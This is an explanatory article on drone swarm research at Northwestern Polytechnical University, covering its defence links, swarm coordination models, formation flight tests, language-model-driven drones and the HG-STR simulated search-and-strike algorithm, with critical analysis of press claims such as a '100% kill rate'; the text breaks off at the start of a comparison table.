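# Drone swarm research at Northwestern Polytechnical University

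## The university, its drone groups and the ideas needed to follow their work

Northwestern Polytechnical University (NPU) is a public engineering university in Xi'an, north-western China, that specialises in aircraft, spacecraft and marine technology. Several of its research groups work on drone swarms, which are groups of unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs) that coordinate on a shared task. The researchers publish on how the drones can hold formation, share sensor data and divide a mission with little human direction. They have flown some of these swarms and tested others only in computer simulation.

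Western analysts often cite the work as a sign that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are interested in AI-driven warfare. The strength of this evidence depends partly on what kind of university NPU is and how broadly one defines "swarm".

### A civilian university with a defence mission

NPU belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, a civilian ministry that also houses the state's regulator for the defence industry. It is not a military school; the PLA has its own universities, the best known being the National University of Defense Technology. The ministry runs seven universities, which Chinese and foreign writers call the Seven Sons of National Defence: NPU, Beihang University, the Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, the Harbin Institute of Technology, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing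 University of Science and Technology.

The arrangement largely explains why a university outside the PLA does defence research. State-owned companies, not the PLA, build most of China's weapons, and they need engineers and laboratories. According to researchers at Georgetown University, about three quarters of the graduates that state defence companies recruit come from the Seven Sons.

One of NPU's three parent institutions was the air force engineering department of a military academy in Harbin, near the Soviet border. In 1970, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, the authorities broke up the academy and moved the department to Xi'an, where it merged into NPU.

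In an overview dated January 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University openly calls itself "dedicated to serving national defense" and says it has supported the development of weapons and equipment. It also says it is the only university to have twice won a "Major Contribution Award" from the party's Central Committee, the State Council and the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA. Chinese universities write such texts with the party in mind, so the rhetoric deserves some skepticism. The award and the university's ancestry are harder to dismiss, but they describe the institution as a whole and don't show whether the PLA requested, funded or has any use for a particular paper on swarms.

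NPU makes drones as well as studying them. Its company, Xi'an ASN Technology, grew out of a drone institute at the university and builds the ASN series of small military drones, some of which the PLA has bought. Very few of the many universities that publish drone algorithms also have a manufacturer, but this does not mean that the algorithms in NPU's swarm papers end up in the company's aircraft. The university also hosts a state key laboratory (a centre with dedicated government funding) for specialised drone technology.

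### Who works on swarms

The Unmanned System Research Institute (无人系统技术研究院) is the most obvious place to look. Its page on the university's research portal lists 516 research outputs. The portal draws topic labels from these outputs and weights each label relative to the most prominent one. In engineering, "unmanned aerial vehicle" ranks first at 100%, followed by autonomous underwater vehicles at 71%, path planning at 51%, cooperative guidance (steering several vehicles towards a common target) at 40% and hypersonic vehicles at 34%. "Weapon systems" and reinforcement learning (training software by trial and error with rewards) both have 12%. Under computer science, the portal gives smaller weights to formation control, communication delay and multi-agent systems, which are all standard swarm problems.

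These weights are not shares of the institute's papers. Turbines score 57%, and the list also includes energy harvesting, lithium batteries and microneedles, so swarms are one of the institute's many engineering interests. "Simulation result" scores 75%, while "experimental result" scores 12%. Some of that gap must come from the fluid dynamics and turbine work, which relies heavily on computer models, so the gap doesn't measure how many swarms have flown. But it is a reason to check whether each swarm paper reports a real flight.

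Other groups approach drone swarms through their own disciplines. In the School of Aeronautics, which studies aircraft and their navigation, Shuhui Bu's group published a method in 2025 that lets drones in a swarm work out their positions from single-camera images and distance measurements. The School of Astronautics, which hosts a state key laboratory of space flight dynamics, contributes expertise in guidance.

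Xuelong Li's group, in the School of Artificial Intelligence, Optics and Electronics, has flown drones that communicate with one another in ordinary language. Li also co-wrote a general review of the field with colleagues from the university's cybersecurity school. The review, *An Overview of Swarm Coordinated Control* by Dengxiu Yu, Jiacheng Li and colleagues, covers path planning, obstacle avoidance and the delays that arise when a swarm switches between arrangements.

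A different Yu, the computer scientist Zhiwen Yu, studies how swarms collect and process data. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2024) explain in *A review of intelligent UAV swarm collaborative perception and computation* that one small drone has too little sensing and computing power for complicated jobs, so several must pool theirs over a wireless network. The survey divides this problem into cooperative sensing and cooperative computing. Cooperative sensing covers which drone collects what data and how the drones combine it. Cooperative computing covers which drone processes which task, how the group shares its processing power and where it stores the results.

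They list smart farming, disaster rescue and battlefield reconnaissance as applications in a single sentence, without any change of tone. This is fairly typical of the field, so the stated purpose of a swarm paper tends to be weak evidence of whether the work is civilian or military. Their list of unsolved problems is more informative. It includes methods that still work as the swarm grows, methods that carry over from one task to another, and "open" swarms, which suggests that they don't think large, adaptable swarms are close to finished.

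Judging by their publications, these look more like separate groups with overlapping interests than one coordinated swarm programme, though publication lists are a poor guide to how a university organises itself.

### What makes a swarm

In a drone swarm, what each drone does depends on what the others are doing, and if one drops out, the rest can take over its part of the job. A hundred drones that are each steered by a pilot, or that each follow a route loaded before take-off, are a crowd rather than a swarm. If one of them drops out, its part of the job goes undone.

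That dependence makes the software hard to write. Wang Yingxun of the Chinese Society of Aeronautics and Astronautics, cited in *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025), a study for the American research organisation CNA, considers the algorithms for coordinating a swarm far more complex than the "fixed script programs" that suffice for single drones.

Some writers define a swarm more strictly. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, applies the term only to drones that organise themselves over short-range links and keep a shared picture of the situation even when an enemy jams their contact with headquarters. It excludes groups in which one operator runs many drones or the drones follow a leader, because such groups can't adapt all at once and have a single point of failure. This definition would exclude much academic work on formation flight, where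 following a leader is a standard way to hold formation. The looser definition, coordination on a shared task, is better for reading NPU's papers, provided the reader also asks how the coordination works.

Whatever the definition, a swarm has to do roughly five jobs:

- **Sensing.** Each drone has to find out where it is, what is around it and where the others are. Usually it has only local observation: it knows what it senses or receives by radio, never the whole situation.
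- **Communicating.** Messages take time and sometimes fail to arrive. At 20 metres per second, a drone whose last position report is half a second old is already 10 metres from where its neighbours place it.
- **Allocating tasks.** Something has to settle which drone goes where, and settle it again when the situation changes.
- **Planning routes.** Each drone needs a path that avoids obstacles and other drones and that it can physically fly.
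- **Keeping formation.** The drones must hold their spacing through turns and gusts. This is harder for fixed-wing drones, which fly like aeroplanes and can't stop in mid-air to let a neighbour catch up.

Researchers often take on one or two of these and assume the rest, which is legitimate but doesn't produce a complete swarm. In a paper on task allocation, every drone may know its exact position, and in a paper on formation, the drones may have no task.

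### Four ways to coordinate four drones

The choice of where decisions are made shapes all five jobs. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) sets out four models, from the most centralised to the least. Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was writing about military command, but the models apply just as well to a rescue.

Suppose that four drones, A to D, are looking for a lost vehicle in a square of countryside four kilometres on a side. The square divides into sixteen cells of one square kilometre, and each drone starts with a column of four. Each carries an ordinary high-definition camera. Yu and colleagues put the compressed video from such a camera at 0.6 to 1 megabit per second. (That is probably on the low side. Their "raw" figure of 3 to 5 megabits can only describe video that some encoder has already shrunk, since truly uncompressed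 high-definition video runs to more than a gigabit per second.)

Under **centralised control**, all four drones send their sensor data to one planner, which gives each its orders. Four video streams need 2.4 to 4 megabits per second, which is manageable, but forty drones would need ten times as much. Four drones with synthetic aperture radar, which builds detailed images from radio echoes, would need 200 to 600 megabits per second on the survey's figures. The drones can avoid sending most of this data by analysing the video on board and sending only a short report. At 100 bytes per second each, the four together use 3.2 kilobits per second, around a thousandth of the video load. However, every drone then has to carry a capable computer, and the planner receives only what that computer detects.

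If D crashes with three cells unsearched, the planner detects that its reports have stopped and divides the cells sensibly among the other drones, because it has their positions. If only D's radio link fails, D carries on with its last orders or flies home, depending on its programming, and the planner may send another drone over the same ground. Losing the planner is much worse, because no drone gets new orders.

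**Hierarchical control** puts a layer of leader drones between the ground and the other drones. If A leads B and C leads D, then B and D send their video to their leaders over a short-range link, and only the leaders report to the ground. This reduces the long-range traffic to two short reports a second. If D crashes, C takes over its cells. If C crashes, D has no leader until some rule promotes it or attaches it to A, while A and B continue unaffected. If the link to the ground is jammed, each pair can still finish its half of the square. Any one failure does less damage than under a single planner, but the leaders matter more than the other drones and need better computers.

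In **coordination by consensus**, no drone is in charge. The drones exchange messages until they agree, by voting or by auction. In an auction, when D stops transmitting, A, B and C each calculate a bid for one of its cells, such as the extra distance they would fly to search it, and broadcast the number. C, in the next column, has the lowest bid and gets the cell. C then has more ground to cover, so its bid for the next cell is higher and B may win that one. Three cells with three bids each take nine messages. At 100 bytes each, they total about as much data as a single camera stream carries in a hundredth of a second, which is why Scharre recommends this model for drones that have only low-bandwidth links.

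The method's weakness is that every drone must receive the same bids. If interference cuts C off from A and B, both sides may assign themselves the same cell and search it twice, which wastes effort but doesn't stop the search. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the size of the swarm, from six with four drones to 780 with forty, so a large swarm can't have every drone negotiate with every other.

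**Emergent coordination** uses no messages. Each drone follows simple rules based on what it can see, such as heading for ground it has not yet covered and turning away from any drone closer than 800 metres. If D crashes, C no longer has a drone to avoid on that side and tends to drift into the gap without being reassigned. Jamming can't disrupt this coordination because it doesn't use radio. Flocks coordinate in a similar way by watching one another, and termites do so by leaving traces in their surroundings as they build.

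The drawbacks are considerable, though. The drones will cover some ground twice, and since none of them has complete information about the search, none can determine when all sixteen cells have been searched. Spotting a small aircraft at 800 metres is difficult even in good light. The drone that finds the vehicle still needs a working radio to report it.

Scharre argues that each model gains some advantages by giving up others. A central planner usually finds a good plan sooner than a decentralised swarm, which may need many rounds of adjustment. But the decentralised swarm reacts faster to local surprises, and an enemy can't disable or hijack it by taking over one controller. It is also less predictable, which is a serious concern if it carries weapons. Scharre thinks the best swarm would switch between models, using bandwidth when available and otherwise relying on local decisions.

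How a swarm coordinates doesn't determine how much a human decides. The planner in a centralised swarm could be a person or a program. A fully decentralised swarm could still need a person to approve each use of force. Scharre suggests this as one option, with a second person setting goals and a third monitoring the health of the aircraft. So "decentralised" in the title of a swarm paper describes how the drones coordinate, not whether they would act without human permission.

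### Intelligentized warfare

The PLA's term for the kind of war in which such swarms would fight is "intelligentized warfare" (the CNA study mostly writes "intelligent warfare"). PLA theorists divide history by "form of war", meaning the main technical character of an era's weapons and systems. Mechanized war came first, then "informatized" war, built around information and networks. Ditter reports that PLA analysts have concluded that the next form, intelligentized warfare, has already begun, driven partly by the possible battlefield uses of artificial intelligence. Chinese specialists broadly agree that drones will be important in it, but they are still arguing about which systems, weapons and doctrine it will require.

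## Swarms that have flown: fixed-wing formations and drones that talk

NPU researchers have helped fly several small groups of drones, including two that coordinated in very different ways. In a test published in 2022, four fixed-wing aircraft flew in formation, three of them each tracking a moving point in the air. In 2023, Li Xuelong's group had five drones search a park for keys while exchanging messages in ordinary language.

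### Four aircraft in formation

In *Flight Test of Autonomous Formation Management for Multiple Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2022), Zhan, Gong and colleagues flew four electric aircraft at an unnamed outdoor site. Each weighed 6 kilograms, had a wingspan of 2.2 metres and took off vertically on rotors before flying like an aeroplane. In aeroplane mode, each had to fly at between 17 and 23 metres per second, so a drone that fell behind could only catch up slowly.

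The lead aircraft followed a list of waypoints and broadcast its position by radio. It also managed a slot for each of the three wingmen. Each slot was a point that moved with the leader, at a set distance from it. A base station on the ground sent corrections that made the satellite positioning accurate to centimetres.

Once all four aircraft were flying, the ground station sent a command to start the formation, and the wingmen joined the leader in a straight line. A second command changed the line to a stepped formation, with the wingmen staggered to one side at different heights. A third dissolved the formation, and the aircraft returned to their separate routes and landed.

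The drones calculated on their own how to reach and hold their slots, which is what "autonomous" in the paper's title refers to. The ground station controlled when they joined, which shape they flew, how far apart they flew and when they left. In Scharre's terms, this is hierarchical control with a single leader.

### How a wingman joins

The joining rule comes from missile interception, where engineers call it parallel approach. A wingman steers so that the bearing to its slot stays constant. Sailors use the same principle to spot a collision course, since two ships will meet if the bearing from one to the other stays constant while the distance shrinks.

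To keep the bearing constant, the wingman must move across the line of sight exactly as fast as the slot does. If the slot crosses the line at speed *u* and the wingman flies at speed *V*, it has to aim ahead of the slot by an angle *η*, where

*V* sin *η* = *u*, so *η* = arcsin(*u* / *V*).

Suppose that the slot crosses the line of sight at right angles at 20 metres per second and the wingman flies at 25. Then sin *η* is 0.8, and the wingman aims about 53 degrees ahead. The rest of its speed, 25 × cos 53° or 15 metres per second, closes the gap, so it covers 150 metres in 10 seconds. (The test aircraft couldn't fly that fast. At their limit of 23 metres per second they would aim about 60 degrees ahead and need 13 seconds. From directly behind the slot they could gain only 3 metres per second, and the same gap would take 50.)

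Unlike a missile, a wingman has to stay with its target after reaching it. In the example, it would reach the slot while still moving at 15 metres per second relative to it, and a second later it would be 15 metres past. It therefore has to slow down as the gap shrinks. Slowing down also corrects its heading. As *V* falls towards 20, the angle rises towards 90 degrees, which is the slot's direction of travel, so the wingman and its slot move together once their speeds match.

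In a companion paper, *Coordinated Formation Guidance Law for Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2022), Gong, Zhou and colleagues explain that the software handles this by setting the wingman's speed from the remaining distance and the error accumulated over time. They add that the missile rule suits formations because a wingman receives its leader's position and speed by radio, whereas a missile has to estimate its target's through a seeker.

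In a turn, aircraft on the outside of the formation have to fly faster than the leader and those on the inside have to fly slower, but their speed range is narrow. If the leader flies a circle of 200 metres' radius at 20 metres per second, an aircraft 30 metres further out has to fly at 23 metres per second and one 30 metres further in at 17. Those are the aircraft's maximum and minimum speeds, so a wider formation can't turn this tightly.

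To reduce the risk of collision, the wingmen first approach their slots horizontally while keeping to different heights. Each wingman climbs or descends to its slot's height only when it is within 2 metres of the slot horizontally.

### What the flight measured

The main published measurement is heading. During 20 seconds of the flight record, the leader turned and the wingmen's headings followed. Zhan and colleagues also plot the aircraft's tracks and conclude that the spacing stayed within the allowable error, but they give no number for the error.

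Gong and colleagues, who appear to describe the same flights, report more frankly that the position error never fully settled. They blame wind and radio delay, which their control software did not account for. At cruising speed, even a delay of a tenth of a second puts a slot 2 metres out of place, which is the farthest a wingman can be from its slot and still count as having joined the formation.

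The team also wrote rules for handling the loss of an aircraft. If the leader stays silent for too long, the wingman with the lowest identification number takes over. If a wingman disappears, the next one moves up into its place. These rules would bring the formation closer to a swarm that can make up for a loss, but the reported flights didn't test them. The paper's triangular formation comes from a simulation in which four real flight computers controlled simulated aircraft.

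NPU shares the credit for the test with Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, another of the Seven Sons. Four of the seven authors (Gong Zheng, Lv Quanhui, Zhou Zan and Wang Zian) also signed the companion paper, which lists only the Nanjing university. NPU's record of *The study of UCAV layered variable structure flight control arithmetic* (Li, Xu and Zhou) lists Zhou Deyun under its School of Electronics and Information. *UAV formation pathtracking method based on vector field* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which NPU researchers wrote with an institute of AVIC, the state aircraft maker, lists Yang Zhen under a school of the same name. The remaining author, Zhan Guang, who is listed first, is almost certainly from NPU too. Each of the two 2022 papers credits the methodology to its own first author, so it's hard to say which university devised the joining rule.

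In *Least global position information based control of fixed-wing UAVs formation flight*, Wang, Lungu and colleagues (2023) describe another NPU formation of small, cheap fixed-wing aircraft, which flew around a racetrack-shaped course using only ordinary satellite positioning and an autopilot. The followers also track a leader, but the control method estimates disturbances and compensates for them, which the 2022 software did not do. Wang and colleagues report excellent accuracy on both the straights and the turns.

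### The drone group chat

Li Xuelong's group has its drones communicate through conversation instead of the usual exchange of coordinates. The drones and a human operator write to one another in what the team calls a group chat, using InternLM, a Chinese open-source large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT). The news coverage relies on a post and a demonstration video from the university, not on a research paper, so it gives little technical detail.

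The demonstration took place in an outdoor park. As the Bangkok Post's *Chinese team creates drones with human brains able to tackle complex tasks* describes it, the operator asked five drones to find a set of keys. Three offered to search, and the other two, which had grippers, offered to fetch. (The same article later has four drones searching, which doesn't quite fit.)

According to China Daily, one drone's camera then detected an object that looked like the key, and the drone posted a photo of it to the chat. The operator confirmed the find from the photo. The drones then exchanged messages about what to do and sent one with a retractable claw to pick up the key.

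The drones divided the search and chose which of them would fetch the key, while a person set the goal and approved the crucial step. The reports describe one successful search and give no success rate, search time or number of attempts. Zhao Bin, a member of the team, told China Daily that a typical application would come out in two years, which would have meant around the end of 2025.

The team named search and rescue, disaster relief, security patrols and logistics as possible uses. Zhao gave the example of a swarm that finds people after a disaster and quickly maps the terrain in 3D. None of these uses is military, but other NPU researchers have applied language models to military drones. The Decoder's *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones* describes a project with the Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute, which designed China's J-20 stealth fighter. The project's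 researchers trained a model on material including radar literature, weapons inventories and combat logs. The project is separate from the group chat, and The Decoder describes it as still in testing.

### What language adds and what it costs

The clearest benefit is that people can follow what the swarm is doing. An operator can read which drone has taken which job, correct a misunderstanding and set a new kind of task without writing new code. A readable message may not give the real reason for a drone's action, but it's much easier to question than a list of coordinates.

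Messages in English need little bandwidth. A sentence of 100 characters takes about 100 bytes, the same as one of the short status reports in the four-drone search example, while a 200-kilobyte photo takes as much as 2,000 such sentences. The amount of reading grows in proportion to the number of pairs of drones. If each of fifty drones posts one message and all the others read it, their models have to process 2,450 messages in total.

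Delay limits what the drones can use language for. If a model takes two seconds to write a message, a fixed-wing drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 40 metres in that time. That delay is acceptable for deciding which drone searches where, but too long for keeping a wingman within 2 metres of its place in the formation. So Li's drones carry separate algorithms for avoiding obstacles and working out their position.

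Errors are probably the most serious drawback. In *Taking Flight with Dialogue*, Lim, Khor and colleagues (2025) tested openly available models in simulation and on a real quadcopter, a hovering drone with four rotors. Their best combination completed 40% of its missions. Their system was different from Li's. Newer models would presumably do better, but in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) conclude that a language model needs standardised interfaces to the drones before it can control a swarm dependably.

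Li and Zhao later contributed to *COHERENT* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which tests how well robots coordinate by talking. It is the closest thing to a follow-up paper, and appeared at a large robotics conference in 2025. NPU is again only one of several institutions involved. The paper lists Zhao under NPU and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, but Li under the laboratory and China Telecom.

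In their system, one language model acts as a central planner and gives a robot a subtask. The robot's own model then picks from a short list of actions the robot can perform. A quadcopter's list has only three: take off, move towards something and land. The robot reports whether the action worked, and the planner adjusts the next step.

The researchers compared this central planner with robots that take turns discussing the next step, where the last to speak sums up and decides. They ran 40 tasks in simulated homes, a shop and a restaurant, using quadcopters, robot dogs and robot arms that all relied on a version of GPT-4. The central planner with feedback completed 39 tasks. Robots that held one round of discussion completed 24, and those that held two rounds completed 15.

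Liu and colleagues conclude that a central planner is crucial, but their results make this less clear. A simpler central planner, with one model choosing every action, completed 25 tasks, only one more than a single round of discussion did. Most of the gain seems to come from the feedback and from separating planning from the choice of actions.

Their explanation of why discussion fails is more convincing. The robots knew too little about one another's abilities, sometimes repeated actions without making progress, and treated proposals as finished actions. In one case, a robot dog suggested putting an apple in a quadcopter's basket, and the quadcopter suggested taking off at once, although the basket was still empty.

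They also tried the system on real machines: three quadcopters, a robot dog and a fixed robot arm. They instructed it to fetch something to eat from the kitchen. The planner detected that the door was closed and had the dog open it. The quadcopters then flew in and brought back the food with the arm's help. Like the search for the keys, this was a single demonstration, but this time a central planner assigned the tasks.

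Researchers are still working on decentralised conversation between robots. In *D-VLC* (2026), two flying robots and a mobile robot with an arm each interpret the scene and make their own decisions while coordinating with the others, though so far only in simulation.

### The swarms on state television

Chinese state television presented much larger swarms in January 2026, when it reported on a test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (Morris, Gao and Cheng 2026, in *PLA Watch*). The broadcaster said that one soldier could control more than 200 drones, and that the drones divide up tasks by algorithm and switch between reconnaissance, diversion and attack.

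The Atlas system was shown in March. Its launch vehicle carries the logo of China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state defence company. According to EurAsian Times' *96 Drones, One Operator* (2026), one vehicle can launch 48 fixed-wing drones, and one command vehicle can control up to 96. At the stated rate of one launch every three seconds, launching all 48 takes almost two and a half minutes. In the demonstration, the drones picked out a command vehicle from three similar targets and hit it.

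Neither report mentions NPU. Its graduates or research may have contributed to either system, but the reports contain no evidence of that.

The numbers are hard to compare with NPU's because the figures of 200 and 96 are state media claims about how many drones one operator can control, which outsiders can't check. Zhan and colleagues flew only four aircraft, and other researchers had already flown 50 fixed-wing drones together. But Zhan's team published its equations, its aircraft's limits and plots from the flight record, though it withholds the raw data on commercial grounds.

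In an article reported in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), CETC's own research institute warned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. It also complained of duplicated projects and hype.

The institute also claimed that China has "fully mastered" formation changes and task allocation for large fixed-wing swarms. CETC has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it's right, Chinese industry has since solved, at much larger scale, the problem that the 2022 flight dealt with. The institute lists coordinating different kinds of machines among its unfinished work. Liu and colleagues tried to do this with quadcopters, a robot dog and a robotic arm.

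## Decision-making in simulation: the 2026 search-and-strike algorithm and related work

*Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations under local observation*, a widely reported NPU paper, presents HG-STR (heterogeneous graph spatio-temporal reasoning), an algorithm that lets each drone in a simulated swarm choose where to search and which target to take on. The paper appeared online on 8 May 2026. Zhang Dong, Fu Jinbo, Wang Mengyang and Shen Tong wrote it, listing affiliations with NPU, including its School of Astronautics, and Xidian University, which is also in Xi'an.

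In the 2022 formation flight, a ground station decided when the aircraft joined up and in what shape. Zhang's team wants the drones to keep making sensible decisions when radio links fail and the swarm splits into smaller groups, leaving each drone with only local observations. The numbers of drones and targets also change, because drones drop out and targets appear and disappear. Ordinary neural networks handle this poorly because their input has a fixed length. A network built for three drones and four targets has seven input slots, so it has no slot for a fifth target.

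According to IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns*, the simulated mission had ten drones covering a square 100 kilometres on a side. If they spread out evenly, each would cover 1,000 square kilometres and be roughly 32 kilometres from its nearest neighbours. Small drones with short-range radios would often lose contact at that distance, even without jamming.

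### Learning to act as a group

Zhang and colleagues call the decision-making part of their software a policy network and cite surveys of multi-agent reinforcement learning, so they very probably trained it with that method. In such training, simulated drones fly many practice missions. The software calculates a reward, a number that rises when the group does well. It then adjusts each drone's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely.

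The people who write the reward largely determine how the drones behave. In *Collaborative decision-making for UAV swarm confrontation based on reinforcement learning* (2025), NPU researchers describe a reward that made their simulated drones' strategies "more aggressive". A reward for keeping a safe distance would make the same software less aggressive.

Training a group is harder than training one drone. When three drones find a lost vehicle, a shared reward doesn't show which of them helped. Each drone's partners are also still learning, so a choice that worked early in training may stop working once their behavior changes. Mixed swarms add the problem of unequal dependence. For example, a drone without a camera may rely heavily on one with a camera, which relies very little on it. *AC-MASAC* (2026), by researchers at Guangdong University of Technology, addresses this problem among others.

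A common remedy is to give the software more information during training than the drones will have in flight. Lian, Li and colleagues (2025), at NPU's School of Aeronautics, take a similar approach in *A multi-UAV cooperative air combat decision-making method*. They merge the observations of all the friendly aircraft into one overall assessment, which helps a second network evaluate the group's performance. In designs of this kind, the aircraft don't need this second network after training.

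Trained drones can decide faster than a central planner. If ten drones have five options each, the group has 5¹⁰ possible combinations, or almost 10 million. A central planner must do a lot of searching to find the best one, even with shortcuts, while a trained drone runs its own observations through its policy once to choose an action.

### A graph, a memory and a filter

Suppose drones A, B and C are searching nine squares of countryside for a lost vehicle. In HG-STR, each drone's software builds a graph, a set of points with lines between them. C's graph has C at the centre, with lines to the other drones within reach, to anything that might be the vehicle and to squares that still need searching. The graph is "heterogeneous" because the software treats a line to another drone differently from a line to a square. A new sighting adds a point to the graph, and nobody has to rebuild the network.

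Now C flies behind a ridge and loses contact. Just before that, A had reported that it was heading for square 4, and C's camera had picked up something moving east towards square 8. If C used only its current observations, it might turn towards square 4, the nearer square, then turn back when the moving object reappeared. Zhang and colleagues describe this wavering as a main problem with interrupted observation. To address it, they give the software a memory, a compressed summary of earlier observations that it updates at each step. This lets C leave square 4 to A and continue towards square 8.

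The memory becomes outdated, though. If the vehicle is moving at 10 metres per second, after a minute it could be 600 metres from where C's camera last saw it. If A crashes in the meantime, C cannot detect this, and square 4 goes unsearched.

When C comes back into range, it receives several messages at once. B may report its battery level, its position and a new sighting of the vehicle. The third part of HG-STR is a filter trained to weight each message by its importance, so the sighting might count for 70% of the combined message and the battery level for 5%. This is useful when a link is open only briefly, but the filter may give too little weight to a kind of message that was rarely important in the simulator.

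A two-level structure turns all this into action. The upper level makes the tactical choice and the lower level carries it out.

### The results

Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that, in simulated search-and-strike missions over several areas, HG-STR completed 37.14% more tasks than traditional rule-based algorithms and made each decision in milliseconds, while global optimisation took seconds. They also report that it succeeded in 94% of tasks when the drones' communication range was extremely short.

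The first figure is less impressive than it looks because the rule-based method was a fairly weak baseline. HG-STR can't have completed more than 100% of its tasks, so the rule-based method completed at most 72.9% if the figure is a relative increase, or 62.9% if it means percentage points. Either way, the rule-based method left more than a quarter of its tasks unfinished. The abstract mentions no comparison with another learned method, which would have been a harder test.

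Global optimisation is a stronger baseline, but the abstract compares it with HG-STR only on speed. It may well have completed as many tasks as HG-STR, or more. IBTimes UK reports a decision time of 6.6 milliseconds for HG-STR. Saving a few seconds of computing makes little difference to a drone with a ten-kilometre flight to its next search area, but it matters more when the situation changes quickly or the swarm is large. The optimiser's bigger disadvantage is probably that it needs information from the whole swarm, which it can't get when communication links are broken.

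The 94% is the most relevant result because the algorithm is meant to cope with poor communication. But a short radio range is a mild substitute for jamming, since drones that are close together can still exchange messages, which presumably arrive intact. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Communication Constraints* (2026), which says that most methods in the field assume overly ideal communication, instead models poor communication by deleting information at random and adding noise to the rest. A real jammer could do worse than either, for instance by also disrupting satellite navigation, so that a drone's own position in its graph would be wrong.

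The abstract also does not mention an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove one part of a system at a time to measure what it contributes. It is therefore unclear from the abstract whether the memory, the filter or the graph contributes most to the 94%.

### The "100% kill rate"

Press reports instead led with a 100 per cent kill rate. PulseAugur's *Chinese scientists develop drone swarm algorithm for 100% target kill rate* cites only an article by Stephen Chen of the South China Morning Post. An excerpt in Feedbagel's *Chinese research team develops HG-STR algorithm for autonomous drone swarm targeting* describes HG-STR as the first known algorithm "capable of achieving a 100 per cent kill rate" at the pace of modern warfare, and attributes the claim to the study itself.

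The 100% figure does not appear in the abstract. IBTimes UK reports that the ten simulated drones found and eliminated all their assigned targets, so the figure probably comes from one set of runs in the body of the paper. The excerpt's full wording also includes the condition that the algorithm runs "fast enough", which suggests that slower algorithms had already achieved 100% and that the novelty was the speed.

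Some details changed as the story spread. According to McFadden's summary in *China's HG-STR algorithm claims 100% kill rate for drone swarms in simulation*, the perfect score held even under jamming, but the abstract gives a figure of 94% for poor communication. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but 94% is the one to use for a swarm with weak links. DroneXL, a drone news site, describes the swarm as operating at "combat-relevant speeds", although the earlier wording seems to refer to how fast the software decides.

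A perfect score in a simulator shows that the software can solve the problem as the programmers set it. How often it would fail on the same problem depends on the number of runs. If it succeeds in all of *n* independent runs, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

Twenty perfect runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, and a hundred with up to 3%. Even a million runs would test only the conditions the programmers included. Perfect scores aren't especially rare in simulated task allocation, and sometimes they mean only that the test was too easy to distinguish good methods from very good ones.

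A kill rate also reflects missed targets but not mistaken attacks. Many simulators give a drone the correct label for a target once it is close enough, but a real drone has to recognise the target from imperfect images, a separate problem that an NPU patent addresses.

DroneXL rightly doubts the 100% figure, which it calls "noise", and stresses that HG-STR is a published algorithm, not a fielded weapon. Its account of how the algorithm works is less reliable. It describes a radar site as a point in the graph linked to the surrounding terrain, the airspace above and the jammers protecting it, and says that forests count as concealment. The abstract and IBTimes UK both list only drones, moving targets and search areas. A radar could be one of the targets, but neither source supports the claim that the drones take forests and ridgelines into account.

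The confusion may have started with the Feedbagel excerpt, which describes a "smart web" that identifies objects as "friend, foe or terrain". "Terrain" there probably refers loosely to search areas. DroneXL's version implies a much richer understanding of the battlefield than a list of unsearched squares provides.

### From simulator to aircraft

NPU researchers are more explicit about the limits of simulation in *Hierarchical Graph-Attention Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), written with Yan'an University for the journal *Drones*. Their system, HG-MARL, coordinates mixed swarms for civilian jobs such as inspection and search and rescue. Like HG-STR, it combines a graph, a memory and two levels of decision-making.

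The team compared HG-MARL with MAPPO and QMIX, two standard learned methods that are stronger baselines than fixed rules. HG-MARL succeeded in 92.9%, 89.8% and 82.6% of tasks in three scenarios. MAPPO's success rates, calculated from the reported gains, were 77.8%, 68.4% and 62.5%. The team also ran tests with degraded communication and with safety features removed. HG-MARL's advantage over both methods was large and statistically significant, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but the simulations don't show that the advantage would hold in real flight.

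To prepare the software for real conditions, the researchers used domain randomisation, varying the simulated conditions during training so that the policy couldn't rely on one setting. A team might vary the wind, the radio delay or the weight of the aircraft. The method helps only with conditions that the team thinks to vary. The 2022 formation's software did not allow for wind or radio delay.

The next step would be a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which real flight computers control simulated aircraft, followed by real flights. The HG-MARL team leaves both to future work.

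Lian and colleagues tested their air-combat method in what they call a "high-fidelity" environment. They cite JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft moves, so the term may refer mostly to the flight physics. Accurate flight physics doesn't guarantee that the aircraft's radar or radio is modeled accurately.

Some swarm papers include both simulations and real flights. Huang (2026), in *Affine formation maneuver control for gate-traversing drone swarms*, reports simulations followed by flights in which seven small DJI Tello quadcopters passed through gates of different heights and angles. Their task was easier in one respect, because the drones had to keep formation but didn't have to decide what to look for. A similar test would still suit HG-STR. Three cheap drones could search a field for a harmless marker, with one radio switched off halfway through. This would reveal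 a good deal about the memory and the filter without requiring a 100-kilometre range.

It would still leave most of a military system untested. Liang reports that the research institute of CETC, the company behind the Atlas swarm, lists five core capabilities that a combat swarm needs. Planning and decision-making is only one of them, and the others include survivability and situational awareness.

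### One method, different purposes

Zhang's, Lian's and the HG-MARL team's papers are a good example of dual use, the overlap between civilian and military technology. All three use graphs to represent a changing group and memory to cope with incomplete observation. They differ mainly in their tasks, partners and funding.

| Paper | Simulated job | Affiliations outside NPU | Funding listed |
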